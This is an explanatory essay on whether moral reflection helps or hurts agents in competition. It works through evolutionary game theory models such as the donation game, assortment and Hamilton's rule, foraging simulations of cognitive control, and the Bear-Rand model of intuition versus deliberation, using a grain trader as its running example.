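# Does moral reflection help or hurt agents in competition?

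## The question and the models used to answer it

Moral reflection means considering, before acting on a strategy, how it affects others or whether it is consistent with a principle. Evolutionary game theorists, experimental economists and moral philosophers have studied different parts of the question of whether agents that reflect this way do better or worse in competition than agents that don't.

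Suppose a seller in a hurry offers two traders in the same port a shipload of grain at a third below the market price. One of them signs. The other asks why the grain is so cheap, learns that a district with a failed harvest had been counting on it, and spends the afternoon deciding whether to take it. If she signs in the end, she has lost an afternoon and made the same deal. If she declines, her rival makes the profit. But people in ports talk, and by next spring some shippers may prefer to deal with the trader who asked. After twenty years, which of them has the larger business, and whose way of trading have the apprentices picked up?

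Other traders could turn down the grain without reflecting morally as she did. One might refuse at once because his father never touched relief grain and neither does he, which is moral behaviour without reflection. Another might think hard all afternoon, but only about how the scandal would affect his credit, and then refuse. This is strategic deliberation, which means working out which action best serves one's own interests in the situation at hand. A record of their contracts would not distinguish the three traders. Most formal models of deliberation in this field concern strategic deliberation, and a reader who mistakes their results for findings about moral reflection may get even the direction of the effect wrong.

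Biologists' use of "altruism" adds to the confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* distinguishes biological altruism, which raises another organism's reproductive fitness whatever the motive, from psychological altruism, which means caring about others' welfare and deliberately benefiting them for their own sake. On that account, morality also requires judgment about how one ought to behave, and sympathy and helpfulness without such judgment are only "proto-morality".

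Even when people give moral reasons for a judgment, those reasons may not have caused it. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that most moral judgments come from quick emotional intuitions and that people invent the justifications afterwards. If that is true of the trader, her afternoon of reflection took time without affecting her decision, because her intuition had already settled it. Haidt does allow that people sometimes reason their way to a moral view, and he names philosophers as likely examples. His critics reply that a quick intuition can itself come from earlier reasoning, in which case reflection may affect judgments years later that seem to be habit.

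The existence of humans who reflect on morality does not show that reflection helps them compete. The philosopher Philip Kitcher has proposed that a capacity to follow norms spread among early humans because it made them reliable coalition partners. On a rival view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out, natural selection produced creatures with general intelligence, who used it to think about right and wrong, among other things. Moral judgment would then be a by-product, which can persist even if it is useless or mildly harmful.

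### What counts as winning

Fitness here means the rate at which a type of agent increases relative to others. A type may increase because its agents leave more offspring who inherit their disposition, or because they attract more imitators. *Transforming the Dilemma* (Taylor and Nowak, 2007) calls these genetic and cultural reproduction and uses the same equations for both. A type can also increase without either, if its agents come to hold a growing share of the land, capital or customers.

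The same mathematics applies to each of these. In one model of imitation, each person picks someone at random, compares earnings from the last round, and, if the other earned more, switches to the other's strategy with a probability proportional to the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) reports that the economist Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that a population of such imitators follows the replicator equation, the standard equation for the spread of biological types. Under this equation, a type's share grows in proportion to its fitness minus the population average. The equation also applies to resources. If each type's capital grows at its own rate, its share of all capital changes by that share times the difference between its own rate and the average rate.

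The answers can still differ. A trader who gives away half her profits may have many admirers but a shrinking business. The answers also depend on whose fitness we measure. *Morality and evolution 4* (2014), a blog post on the history of ethics, lists individuals, lineages, social classes and institutions as candidates, and suggests that the moral codes of empires mainly served imperial institutions and the families at their head. On that account, a soldier who dies for such a code raises their fitness rather than his own.

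### The donation game

Researchers need a situation simple enough to calculate with, and the usual choice is the donation game, which *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) still treats as the benchmark for models of cooperation. Two agents meet. Each can cooperate, which costs the actor c and gives the partner a larger benefit b, or defect, which costs nothing and gives nothing. With b = 4 and c = 1, the agent in the row earns:

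| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | −1 |
| **Agent defects** | 4 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agent earns 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever its partner does. But if both defect, each gets 0 instead of the 3 each would get if both cooperated.

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a single donation game, mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 0 to −1, while mutual cooperation is not, since switching to defection raises a player's payoff from 3 to 4. Correct strategic deliberation about a single game therefore always ends in defection. The payoffs do not settle where moral reflection ends, because that depends on the principles of whoever is reflecting.

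The average payoff per interaction in the game equals (b − c) times the rate of cooperation. With b − c = 3, agents in a population where 60% of acts are cooperative earn 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average, so the cooperation rate also measures how well the population does as a whole. The gain from cooperation shrinks to zero as the cost c approaches the benefit b. At c = b, no strategy can make cooperation a best reply, however much of the past it takes into account.

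The prisoner's dilemma leaves out much of morality. For example, it has no third parties. Two traders who fix prices are cooperating with each other, but the payoffs don't include the effect on their customers. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) argue in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* that the field has relied too heavily on prisoner's dilemmas. They think games played in sequence, where one person must trust another to act well later, fit honesty, responsibility and vengefulness much better.

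### Why unconditional cooperators lose

Nash equilibrium is a test for players who can choose, whereas evolutionary models usually start with agents whose behaviour is fixed. In *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, for instance, individuals are "hardwired" to cooperate or to defect. These agents neither deliberate strategically nor reflect morally, so the model tests moral behaviour on its own, and any effect of reflection would be additional.

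For hardwired types the relevant test is evolutionary stability. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if rare mutants cannot displace it once nearly everyone uses it. The biologist John Maynard Smith made this exact. Write π(A|B) for the payoff of strategy A against strategy B. Then S is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy M, one of two conditions holds:

- π(S|S) > π(M|S), or
- π(S|S) = π(M|S) and π(S|M) > π(M|M).

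The second condition deals with ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a game that pays 2 each when both players choose the first option and 1 each in every other case. If everyone chooses the second option, nobody gains by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But a mutant who chooses the first option does no worse than the rest, and two such mutants earn 2 each when they meet, so they spread and the population moves away from the equilibrium.

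In the donation game, defection meets the definition because a defector among defectors earns 0, while a cooperator among them earns −1. Unconditional cooperation does not meet it, because a defector among cooperators earns 4 and the cooperators earn only 3. The definition assumes a very large population, and Taylor and Nowak warn that meeting it does not guarantee protection in a small one.

The replicator equation shows how the collapse goes. Let x be the share of cooperators in a well-mixed population, meaning one where everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else. A cooperator receives 4 from a fraction x of partners and always pays 1, so its fitness is 4x − 1. A defector receives the same gifts and pays nothing, so its fitness is 4x. The population average works out at 3x. Hence

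dx/dt = x[(4x − 1) − 3x] = −x(1 − x).

*Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks* (2020) derives the result −cx(1 − x) for any b and c. The benefit b drops out because cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of partners and so receive the same benefit on average. Their payoffs differ only by the cost c, so even a tenfold increase in b would not improve the cooperators' prospects.

In that study, defectors take over even when the population starts with nineteen cooperators for every defector. Under the equation with c = 1, they reach half the population after about 2.9 units of time and 99% after about 7.5, while the average payoff falls from 2.85 towards zero. Nowak (2006) points out in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* that this is odd, because a population of cooperators has the highest average fitness, yet natural selection steadily lowers average fitness.

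Cooperators do even worse in small populations. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) finds that they earn less than defectors in a finite population, whatever the proportion of each. By Nowak's formulas, the gap in a population of N is c + b/(N − 1), which includes the second term because a cooperator cannot receive its own gift. With a benefit b of 4 and a cost c of 1, the gap is about 1.04 among 100 agents and 2 among five.

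In this game, people who adapt more intelligently than by copying a neighbour would reach the same result. Defection earns more at every mixture, so anyone who switches only to improve their earnings will switch to it. In larger games, smarter adjustment by individuals does not always remove more mistakes from the population. The replicator equation eventually eliminates any strategy that does strictly worse than another against all opponents, provided that every strategy is present at the start. Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm showed in 2011 that two learning rules that assume people are more rational do not guarantee this.

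### When two ways of life are both stable

If the same two agents may meet again, an agent can answer today's defection tomorrow. Nowak compares agents who always defect with agents who play tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. Let w be the probability of another round. At w = 1/2 a pair plays two rounds on average, and the totals become:

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-defect |
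|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 6 | −1 |
| **Always-defect** | 4 | 0 |

Now both strategies are evolutionarily stable, and the starting point decides which one takes over. Tit-for-tat earns more whenever its share of the population exceeds one third. Below that, defectors do. The set of starting points from which a strategy takes over is its basin of attraction, and where two strategies are both stable, the one with the larger basin is risk-dominant. Here that is tit-for-tat, with two thirds of the range. (A quicker check is to ask which does better against an even mix of the two: 6 − 1 beats 4 + 0.)

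Stability is easier to achieve than risk dominance. With b = 4 and c = 1, tit-for-tat is evolutionarily stable once w exceeds 1/4, but it becomes risk-dominant only above 2/5. At w = 0.3, it resists invasion once established, but it spreads only if it starts with more than about 78% of the population. Showing that a disposition is stable therefore doesn't show that it would have spread. In *Evolution of Cooperation*, Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013) say that reciprocity in general may be stable and still be unable, by itself, to invade a population of defectors.

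### Assortment

Non-random encounters let cooperation get started. In *Assortment of encounters and evolution of cooperativeness*, Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza (1982) observed that game theorists had tacitly assumed random encounters, which seem to be rare in nature, and that dropping this assumption removes much of the difficulty of explaining how cooperation evolves. Fletcher and Doebeli (2008), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, treat assortment as the most fundamental requirement for altruism to evolve.

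Assortment is the degree to which agents meet their own type more often than chance would have it. Suppose that each agent spends a fraction r of its interactions with its own type and the rest with partners drawn at random. A cooperator's fitness is then 3r + (1 − r)(4x − 1), and a defector's is (1 − r)4x. Subtract one from the other and almost everything cancels, leaving 4r − 1. For any b and c the difference is rb − c, and the replicator equation becomes

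dx/dt = (rb − c)x(1 − x).

Unconditional cooperators therefore win from any starting share, however small, when r times b exceeds c, which in this game means r above 1/4. At r = 1/2, the earlier collapse runs exactly in reverse. Starting from one cooperator among nineteen defectors, cooperators make up half the population after 2.9 units of time. The benefit matters again because it now goes disproportionately to other cooperators.

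Biologists call the condition Hamilton's rule, where r is genetic relatedness. Full siblings have r = 1/2 and first cousins have r = 1/8, so in a game with b = 4 and c = 1, unconditional helping spreads among siblings and dies out among cousins. *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters* also calculates assortment for cultural inheritance and for agents who choose partners using imperfect clues about their type, which is closer to the traders' situation. Geography can also create assortment. In lattice models by Martin Nowak and Robert May, agents play only their neighbours. Defectors take over the grid at some payoffs, but at others patches of cooperators persist indefinitely, even though defection is the better reply in every encounter.

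Assortment and repetition also reinforce each other. With w = 1/2, rare tit-for-tat players can invade a population of defectors once r exceeds 1/7, whereas unconditional cooperators need r above 1/4. Ale and colleagues found more generally that a little reciprocity greatly lowers the relatedness needed for cooperation.

The rule's most important condition is that agents compete less locally than they cooperate. If a trader helps her neighbour, and the neighbour's extra business is taken from other cooperators on the same street, her type gains little. Akdeniz and van Veelen explain that when competition is exactly as local as cooperation, the gain is cancelled completely, and altruism is not favoured at any ratio of benefit to cost. The simple threshold also depends partly on the donation game, in which defecting gains the same amount whatever the partner does. In other prisoner's dilemmas,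 assortment can produce lasting mixtures of the two types, or two stable states. The link between assortment and cooperation is weaker still outside the prisoner's dilemma, and *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality* notes that positive assortment does not stabilise cooperation in every game with two players and two strategies.

### Where reflection could enter

In a model that includes agents who reflect, reflection could change their fitness in several ways. It takes time and effort, which directly reduce the payoff, and the delay may let a faster rival close the deal first. Reflection may also change how often an agent cooperates and with whom, which is a loss among strangers who never meet again but possibly a gain among partners who reciprocate. Partners may also notice the pause and might interpret it as a sign of scruples or of temptation.

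Reflection may also change what the agent wants. Someone who examines her motives may still approve of them afterwards (reflective endorsement), or she may give up the ambitions that were making her rich. A group with many reflective members might outgrow its rivals even while those members fall behind its less scrupulous ones. Over long periods, if an agent's values affect how quickly it gathers resources, the effect compounds. If one fortune grows at 3% a year and another of the same size at 2%, the first is more than two and a half times as large after a century.

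## The price of deliberation in time and effort

The trader loses the same afternoon whether she spends it thinking about the failed harvest or about her own credit. Researchers have modelled the time and effort of thinking almost entirely for strategic deliberation, with agents that work out how to feed themselves or which prize to pick.

Deliberation takes little extra energy. *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) reports an analysis by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar, who found that a brain working on a task uses only about 5% more energy than a resting one. Having a brain that can learn may be a greater burden. *Nematode mind* reports that biologists have linked learning and memory to slower development, lower fertility and shorter lives, although such correlations can have other causes. *How does stochasticity in learning impact the accumulation of knowledge*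 presents a mathematical model in which learning reduces the number of offspring, and this loss can prevent learning from evolving when individuals learn inefficiently. But an agent that already has such a brain bears these burdens whether or not it reflects on morality, so what reflection adds is mostly time.

Extra time doesn't always improve a decision. Rats identify an odour from a single sniff of about 300 milliseconds, and *Learning and cognition in highspeed decision making* reports that more sniffing doesn't make them more accurate. Deliberation can be worth the time only when the agent still has something to find out or work out.

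### Foragers that stop to plan

In *The evolution and devolution of cognitive control*, Tomlin, Rand and colleagues (2015) simulated a population of foragers competing for food. Each forager loses a fixed amount of energy every time step and finds food with probability R, which measures how rich the environment is. The fuller it already is, the less energy it gains from eating. Foragers with higher average energy leave more offspring.

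Psychologists distinguish automatic processing, which is fast but rigid, from controlled processing, which is slow but flexible. In the simulation, a forager acting automatically eats everything it finds at once. Under control, it considers its energy level, its stored food and how often it has been finding more, then eats the amount that will serve it best over time and stores the rest. Since a meal does more for a hungry animal than for a full one, the planner gets more out of the same food. It pays in speed. When an automatic and a controlled forager reach the same food together, the automatic one takes all of it. (Tomlin and colleagues also tried weaker versions of this rule, and the results were similar as long as the automatic forager won more than half of these contests.)

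Tomlin and colleagues simulated foragers that each inherit a number C, the probability of acting under control (planning rather than grabbing) in any given step. Every run began with C at zero, and in each generation 5% of offspring mutated, with C moving up or down by 0.02. The simulation ran for 100,000 generations in environments with R = 0.005, 0.025 and 0.125, where a higher R means a richer environment. Control did best in small populations with scarce food, because foragers in larger populations run into each other more often and planners lose those contests, and because planners gain less by saving when the environment is richer. At the higher values of R, some population sizes produced a stable compromise in which foragers sometimes planned and sometimes grabbed.

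Planning can also change the conditions that favoured it. In one set of simulations, the population grew whenever its average energy was above a threshold. With a low threshold, small populations evolved a high level of planning and grew. Crowding then led to more contests over food, and automatic behaviour returned. With a high threshold, only planners could get enough energy from the food to sustain the population. Small populations died out before planning spread, while large ones lasted long enough for it to take over almost completely.

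In another set, the population stayed at 10,000 but foragers could enrich their environment, on the assumption that invention requires both spare energy and thought. When food started out moderately scarce, control became more common and food became more plentiful. Saving then mattered less, so automatic foragers took over, the improvements decayed, and scarcity favoured control again. This cycle repeated indefinitely.

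Tomlin and colleagues checked whether making automatic foragers so wasteful had biased the contest. They let the automatic eating rule evolve too and gave automatic foragers access to stored food, and control still rose and fell.

### How the payoff depends on what others do

Selection is frequency-dependent when a type's fitness depends on how common it is. Toupo, Strogatz and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary game dynamics of controlled and automatic decision-making*, reduced the foraging simulation to a few equations with two pure types. Let x be the share of controlled agents, ρ the basic chance of finding food and β the speed advantage of automatic agents. In each period the two types obtain food with probabilities

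- automatic: p_A = ρ(1 + βx)
- controlled: p_C = ρ(1 − β(1 − x))

Both probabilities rise as controlled agents become more common, because everyone then has slower rivals. The gap between them is always ρβ.

Eating a fraction z of a find yields fitness z/(a + z), where a small value of a means that returns diminish quickly. An automatic agent eats each find whole, so its average fitness is p_A/(1 + a). A controlled agent spreads each find evenly over the expected wait for the next one, which gives it p_C/(a + p_C). With a = 0.15, the formulas give these results:

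| ρ | β | Controlled vs automatic, when control is rare | Controlled vs automatic, when control is nearly universal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.33 vs 0.09 | 0.40 vs 0.11 | Control takes over |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.03 vs 0.09 | 0.40 vs 0.17 | Depends on the starting point |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.80 vs 0.70 | 0.84 vs 0.87 | The two types coexist |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.14 vs 0.43 | 0.77 vs 0.85 | Automatic agents take over |

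In the second row, a lone planner among grabbers almost never reaches food first, so it starves. But if planners make up more than about 12% of the population, they meet enough slow rivals to spread, much as tit-for-tat spreads only above a threshold. In the third row, each type does better when it is rare, and the population settles at about 80% planners.

Toupo and colleagues found cycles only when the environment responded slowly to changes in the population. When it responded quickly, either planners and grabbers settled into a stable mixture or one type took over. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* places a related model by Rand and his collaborators in a broad class of games in which players change a shared resource that in turn affects their payoffs, so the cycles can also occur outside foraging.

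### When a rival can end the search

A hermit crab that finds an empty shell when no other crab is around will inspect it carefully. If another crab is nearby, a longer inspection gives that crab more chance to take the shell. Hintze, Phillips and Hertwig (2015), in *The Janus face of Darwinian competition*, turned this into a task for simulated agents. Each agent holds an urn of known value and can draw samples from another urn of unknown value. The urns have average values of 1, 2, 3 or 4, and single draws vary around the average, so more draws give a better estimate. After each draw, the agent keeps its own urn, takes the other one or draws again.

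Populations of 1,024 agents evolved for 500,000 rounds of selection in three environments. Under indirect competition, each agent chose without interference and competed with others only through the number of offspring its payoff earned. Under direct competition, two agents sampled the same unknown urn, and the game ended as soon as either decided. Under extreme competition, each agent sampled the other's urn and could take it, leaving its own behind.

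| Competition | Sampling that evolved | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Many draws, and more when draws varied more | 3.12 |
| Direct | Fewer draws, adjusted only moderately to the variation | 3.01 |
| Extreme | One draw, the minimum allowed | 2.49 |

An agent that always took the better of two urns would average 3.125, and one that chose at random would average 2.5, so the undisturbed agents had evolved to choose almost perfectly.

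Two agents who can only keep or swap two urns always end up with the same two urns between them, so their average payoff is fixed at 2.5. Hintze and colleagues treat the average payoff of 2.49 as a sign of how much damage extreme competition does, but it would have been about the same if every agent had drawn fifty samples. Better evidence is that agents who took a second sample lost out to agents who didn't, even when draws varied so much that a single draw gave them very little information.

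Deliberation hurts an agent when a rival can act before the agent finishes deliberating, but fierce competition alone doesn't select against it. Agents under indirect competition also competed for places in the next generation, and the careful ones won. Wu and Pulcu (2026), in *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, put 1,000 strategies for choosing between gambles into competition and deliberately left out time pressure. The winning strategies took more risks, but they also tracked the difference in value between the options more precisely.

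A rival can also think while an agent deliberates. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) points out that in chess and other games with clocks, only the player whose turn it is loses clock time, though both players can use that time to think.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, measured how delay affects performance by having AI models play six kinds of video game, with the clock either paused while they decided or left running. With the clock paused, GPT-6.1-sol, a language model that took about 19 seconds to respond, beat Jev, a decision model that took half a second, in five of the six. With the clock running, GPT-6.1-sol scored 1.51 out of 100 on average and Jev scored 13.51.

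### What connection between populations changes

Mosleh, Kyker and colleagues (2020), in *Globalization and the rise and fall of cognitive control*, asked whether deliberation fares better in small neighbourhoods or in one connected world. In their model a controlled decision is worth 1 but costs c. Contact with automatic agents adds or subtracts up to w. An automatic decision is worth less than 1 in a harsh environment, but controlled agents improve the environment for everyone, for example by inventing irrigation, which makes it less dangerous not to plan for drought. If x is the average level of control and the environment adjusts at once, the payoffs are

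- controlled: 1 − c + w(1 − x)
- automatic: x

When c = 0.5 and w = −0.15, automatic agents get in the way of controlled ones. In a fully mixed population, the two payoffs are equal when x is about 0.41, and everyone earns 0.41. If everyone always used control, everyone would earn 0.5, but a single automatic agent among them would earn 1. This is close to the problem of the unconditional cooperator, since controlled agents do the work that produces improvements and automatic agents benefit from it.

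Mosleh and colleagues then placed 100 agents in a ring, each with two neighbours. They made imitation, interaction and the environment each either local (limited to neighbours) or global (including everyone). When w was negative, control was most common if all three were local, and almost any global connection reduced it substantially. A global environment spreads the benefits of thinking to automatic agents everywhere instead of keeping them near the agents who did the thinking.

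When w was positive, meaning that thinkers profit from the thoughtless, global contact could raise the level of control somewhat. Mosleh and colleagues' examples of such profit include selling the thoughtless drugs, alcohol and low-quality news. A thinker who morally objected to such sales would give up the advantage that makes wider contact good for deliberation.

Connection also makes crashes in control worse. When the environment changed slowly and agents could imitate anyone, the whole population swung between almost entirely controlled and almost entirely automatic processing. When agents imitated only their neighbours, neighbourhoods swung at different times, so control usually survived somewhere and could spread again. These results come from a very simple model, which Mosleh and colleagues present as a source of hypotheses, not quantitative predictions.

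### Recent evidence on selection for thinking

Evidence from living animals is weak. In *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness*, Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies of 26 species in which researchers tested individual animals' learning, memory or self-control and then recorded how well they survived or bred. Most of the relationships (149 of 211) were not statistically significant. Among the rest, better performers usually had higher fitness (48 cases, versus 14 in which they had lower fitness). Larger studies were less likely to find any effect, as one would expect if small studies with striking results were easier to publish.

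Evolution can favour agents that deliberate little, even when deliberation carries no direct penalty. Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains*, simulated the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns either to end the game and take the larger share of a pot or to pass and let the pot double. A perfectly rational, selfish player reasons backwards from the last move and ends the game immediately. The simulated agents could reason various numbers of steps ahead without penalty, but errors in one step carried over into the next, and deep reasoners died out. With the error rate that best fitted one set of human experiments, about 60% of the population settled on a single step of reasoning, biased towards hoping for a bigger pot, and 40% on none. Agents that always ended the game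 immediately never took over. The deliberation here is again strategic, and more of it would have led agents towards a worse result for both players.

### What carries over to moral reflection

Moral reflection costs as much time as planning, but what the agent learns concerns other people's welfare and needn't raise its own payoff. Toupo and colleagues' equations show how much difference that makes. Suppose an agent pauses for as long as a planner does, but thinks about whether anyone else needs the food, concludes that taking it is fine, and then eats it all at once. It obtains food with probability p_C and uses it no better than an automatic agent, so its fitness is p_C/(1 + a). The share x of such agents then changes at the rate

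dx/dt = −[ρβ/(1 + a)]x(1 − x).

This has the same form as the equation for the collapse of unconditional cooperators, with the loss from delay in place of the loss from giving. In the environment where planners earned almost four times as much as grabbers (ρ = 0.1, β = 0.25), a rare moral reflector whose reflection never leads it to give anything up earns 0.065 against the grabbers' 0.087. It would have to get a third more out of each find to match them. Where speed matters most (β = 0.95), it would need twenty times as much.

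The extra return would have to come from something the foraging models leave out, such as partners who offer better terms to a trader they trust. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated planners, who anticipate how their success affects the population and the environment, might keep both control and average fitness high, but they didn't test this. A planner who holds back for everyone's sake can be exploited just as an unconditional cooperator can, though it might do better where the benefits stay local.

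The delay is easier to avoid than these models imply, because an agent can reflect before the opportunity arrives. A trader who has already decided never to buy grain intended for relief can refuse it in a minute, provided she can recognize it. Pan and colleagues found a similar benefit from reflecting on strategy in their video games. Between attempts, the slow model studied the fast model's failures and wrote it short instructions. After two rounds, the fast model's average score had risen from 13.51 to 24.19 without any consultation during play. Rules made in advance work less well in situations that nobody foresaw, so an agent may still gain by stopping to think occasionally. In a model by Adam Bear and David Rand, agents choose whether to stop and think before they decide whether to cooperate.

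## Whether selection favours deliberation that supports cooperation

Bear and Rand (2016), in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, simulated agents that don't know whether an encounter will have later consequences. An agent can find out only by deliberating, which lowers its payoff. This deliberation is strategic, since it is about whether defecting will hurt the agent later and not about how its partner fares. Bear and Rand concluded that selection can favour agents that deliberate in order to defect, but never agents that deliberate in order to cooperate.

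### Two kinds of encounter

Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017), in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, set out the model more fully. A fraction 1 − p of encounters are social dilemmas, which here are donation games between agents that will never meet again. The remaining fraction p are coordination games, which stand for encounters with a future. An agent that exploits its partner in one of these soon loses what it gained, because the partner stops cooperating or others hear about it, and the partner recovers its loss by switching to defection. Bear and colleagues simplify this by giving both agents zero whenever one cooperates and the other defects. With b = 4 and c = 1, an agent earns:

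| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates in a social dilemma** | 3 | −1 |
| **Defects in a social dilemma** | 4 | 0 |
| **Cooperates in a coordination game** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defects in a coordination game** | 0 | 0 |

In a coordination game, defecting against a cooperating partner therefore costs an agent 3.

Thinking lowers an agent's payoff, and lowers it more when the agent is busy. For each encounter the model draws the size of this loss at random, with every value between 0 and d equally likely. Each agent inherits a habit and a threshold T, the largest loss it will accept in order to think. If the loss would be T or less, the agent thinks, learns which game it is in and can choose its action to suit that game. If the loss would be greater, the agent follows its habit, which is the same in both games. The agent therefore thinks in a fraction T/d of encounters,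 and its average loss when it does is T/2.

An intuitive defector defects by habit and never deliberates. A population of intuitive defectors is stable at every value of p, because an agent that cooperates with a defector never gains anything. A dual-process cooperator cooperates by habit, but when it deliberates and finds itself in a social dilemma, it defects. Deliberation saves it c in the fraction 1 − p of encounters that are dilemmas, so thinking is worth c(1 − p) on average, and its best threshold is

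T = c(1 − p).

The habit of cooperating must also gain an agent more than it loses. Among dual-process cooperators, an agent with this habit gains b − c in each coordination game, where a habitual defector would get nothing, but loses c in each dilemma. The gains are larger if p(b − c) is greater than c(1 − p), which simplifies to p > c/b. With b = 4 and c = 1, dual-process cooperation is an equilibrium once more than a quarter of encounters have future consequences. As with tit-for-tat, risk dominance is harder to achieve than stability. With d = 1, dual-process cooperators do better than intuitive defectors in an even mix of the two only if p is above about 0.3.

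### Who gains when an agent thinks

Suppose that half of all encounters are coordination games (p = 0.5) and that d = 1. Then T = 0.5, so a dual-process cooperator deliberates half the time and pays 0.25 on average when it does. Including intuitive cooperators, which cooperate by habit and never deliberate, the average payoffs are:

| | Among intuitive cooperators | Among dual-process cooperators | Among intuitive defectors |
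|---|---|---|---|
| **Intuitive cooperator** | 3 | 2 | −0.5 |
| **Dual-process cooperator** | 3.125 | 2.125 | −0.375 |
| **Intuitive defector** | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Among intuitive cooperators, a dual-process cooperator earns 3 when it follows its habit. When it deliberates, it earns 3 in coordination games and 4 in dilemmas, for an average of 3.25 after subtracting 0.25 for deliberating. Its overall average is 3.125, so it invades. Once every agent behaves this way, each agent's partners defect in half of all dilemmas, and the average payoff drops to 2.125. An agent that went back to cooperating without deliberating would get only 2.

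Deliberation therefore benefits the agent who deliberates but lowers the population's average payoff. Dual-process cooperators earn 0.125 more than intuitive cooperators against every kind of partner, so in a population of these two types their share x grows at the rate 0.125x(1 − x). Unconditional cooperators in the plain donation game die out by the same equation, but eight times as fast. The average agent loses 0.875, of which 0.125 is the effort of thinking and 0.75 is the value of cooperation that no longer takes place.

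The population loses more when deliberation takes less effort. At d = 2, agents deliberate in a quarter of encounters and earn about 2.56 on average. At d = 0.5, they deliberate in every encounter, never cooperate in a dilemma, and earn 1.25. All of these populations still do better than one of intuitive defectors, who earn nothing.

Selection could in principle favour agents that defect by habit and think in order to cooperate, but thinking benefits such an agent only if the encounter is a coordination game and its partner has also stopped to think. Suppose the probability of a coordination game is p = 0.2, and the other agents deliberate whenever the effort would take 0.5 or less off their payoff, which is half the time. If an agent gains 3 when both conditions hold, thinking is worth 0.2 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.3 on average, so the agent does best with a threshold of 0.3. Once everyone adopts that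 threshold, thinking is worth only 0.18. Selection therefore keeps favouring agents that deliberate less than the others, until nobody deliberates.

### An agent that thinks about joint welfare

The model has no agent that reflects morally, but its payoffs determine how one would fare. Suppose an agent asks which action would leave it and its partner best off together. In a social dilemma, cooperating adds b − c = 3 to their total payoff whatever the partner does. In a coordination game, cooperating raises the total if the partner cooperates and makes no difference otherwise. The agent should cooperate in both games, so learning which game it is in can't change its decision.

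If the agent realizes this, it stops deliberating and becomes an intuitive cooperator, which earns 0.125 less per encounter than a dual-process cooperator. If it keeps deliberating as often as before, it earns 0.25 less. This kind of moral reflection does worse in the model because it reaches the same answer in every game the model includes.

Thinking about joint welfare becomes useful when helping sometimes lowers the pair's total payoff. Suppose that one encounter in five is a social dilemma in which helping reduces the agent's payoff by 6 instead of 1 and still adds 4 to the partner's. Refusing to help in that dilemma leaves the pair better off by 2. For an agent that gives both payoffs equal weight, thinking is worth a fifth of that, so its threshold is 0.4. With d = 1, this agent would earn 0.4 more per encounter than a cooperator that never checked. A strategic deliberator would earn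 more still, because it would also refuse to help in the ordinary dilemmas.

Cooperation may instead harm a third party, as price fixing harms the traders' customers. A trader who reflects on this harm and refuses to take part avoids a loss if her partner would never have repaid her cooperation. If the partner would have cooperated for years, she gives up the larger gain from a coordination game. The effect of her reflection on her fitness depends on which kind of partner she refuses more often.

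In *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, Myrseth and Wollbrant object that Bear and Rand's model rules out altruists, although altruism is common among people. Altruists disappear in the model, just as unconditional cooperators do in the donation game. Myrseth and Wollbrant are right that the model describes only self-interested cooperation, but altruists added to the same population would still die out without assortment or some other advantage.

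### When thinking can add cooperation

The claim that selection never favours deliberating in order to cooperate depends on how the costs of deliberation are distributed. Jagau and van Veelen (2017), in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation*, showed that under other distributions, selection can favour dual-process defectors, which defect by habit but switch to cooperation when they deliberate and realise that the interaction will be repeated.

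For example, suppose p is still 0.2, but deliberating reduces an agent's payoff by 0.1 in four encounters out of five and by 1 in the fifth, when the agent is in a hurry. If everyone deliberates except when hurried, an agent's partner has deliberated 80% of the time, and the expected benefit of deliberating is 0.2 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.48. This is more than 0.1 and less than 1, so nobody gains by deliberating slightly less than the others, and deliberation persists. Each agent earns about 0.30, compared with nothing in a population of intuitive defectors. In a mix with intuitive defectors, these agents spread once they exceed about 21% of the population.

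The same can happen with hump-shaped distributions such as the normal, as Jagau and van Veelen (2016) explained in an earlier summary of the work. Most costs then lie close together, so a threshold above the hump covers nearly all encounters. Such distributions seem at least as realistic as a uniform one. But a dual-process defector still cooperates only when it expects to profit later, so its deliberation is no more moral than a dual-process cooperator's.

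Bear and colleagues found another way for deliberation to increase cooperation. In the original model, an agent's habitual response is the same in every situation, but people often sense quickly whether they are likely to deal with someone again, for example from the person's accent. If intuition distinguishes the games well enough, selection can favour agents that Bear and colleagues call dual-process attenders. An attender habitually cooperates in what looks like a coordination game and defects in what looks like a dilemma, and it deliberates to correct mistakes in both directions. For example, a trader who habitually distrusts foreigners might realize on reflection that a foreign merchant will be back every spring, and start dealing with him fairly.

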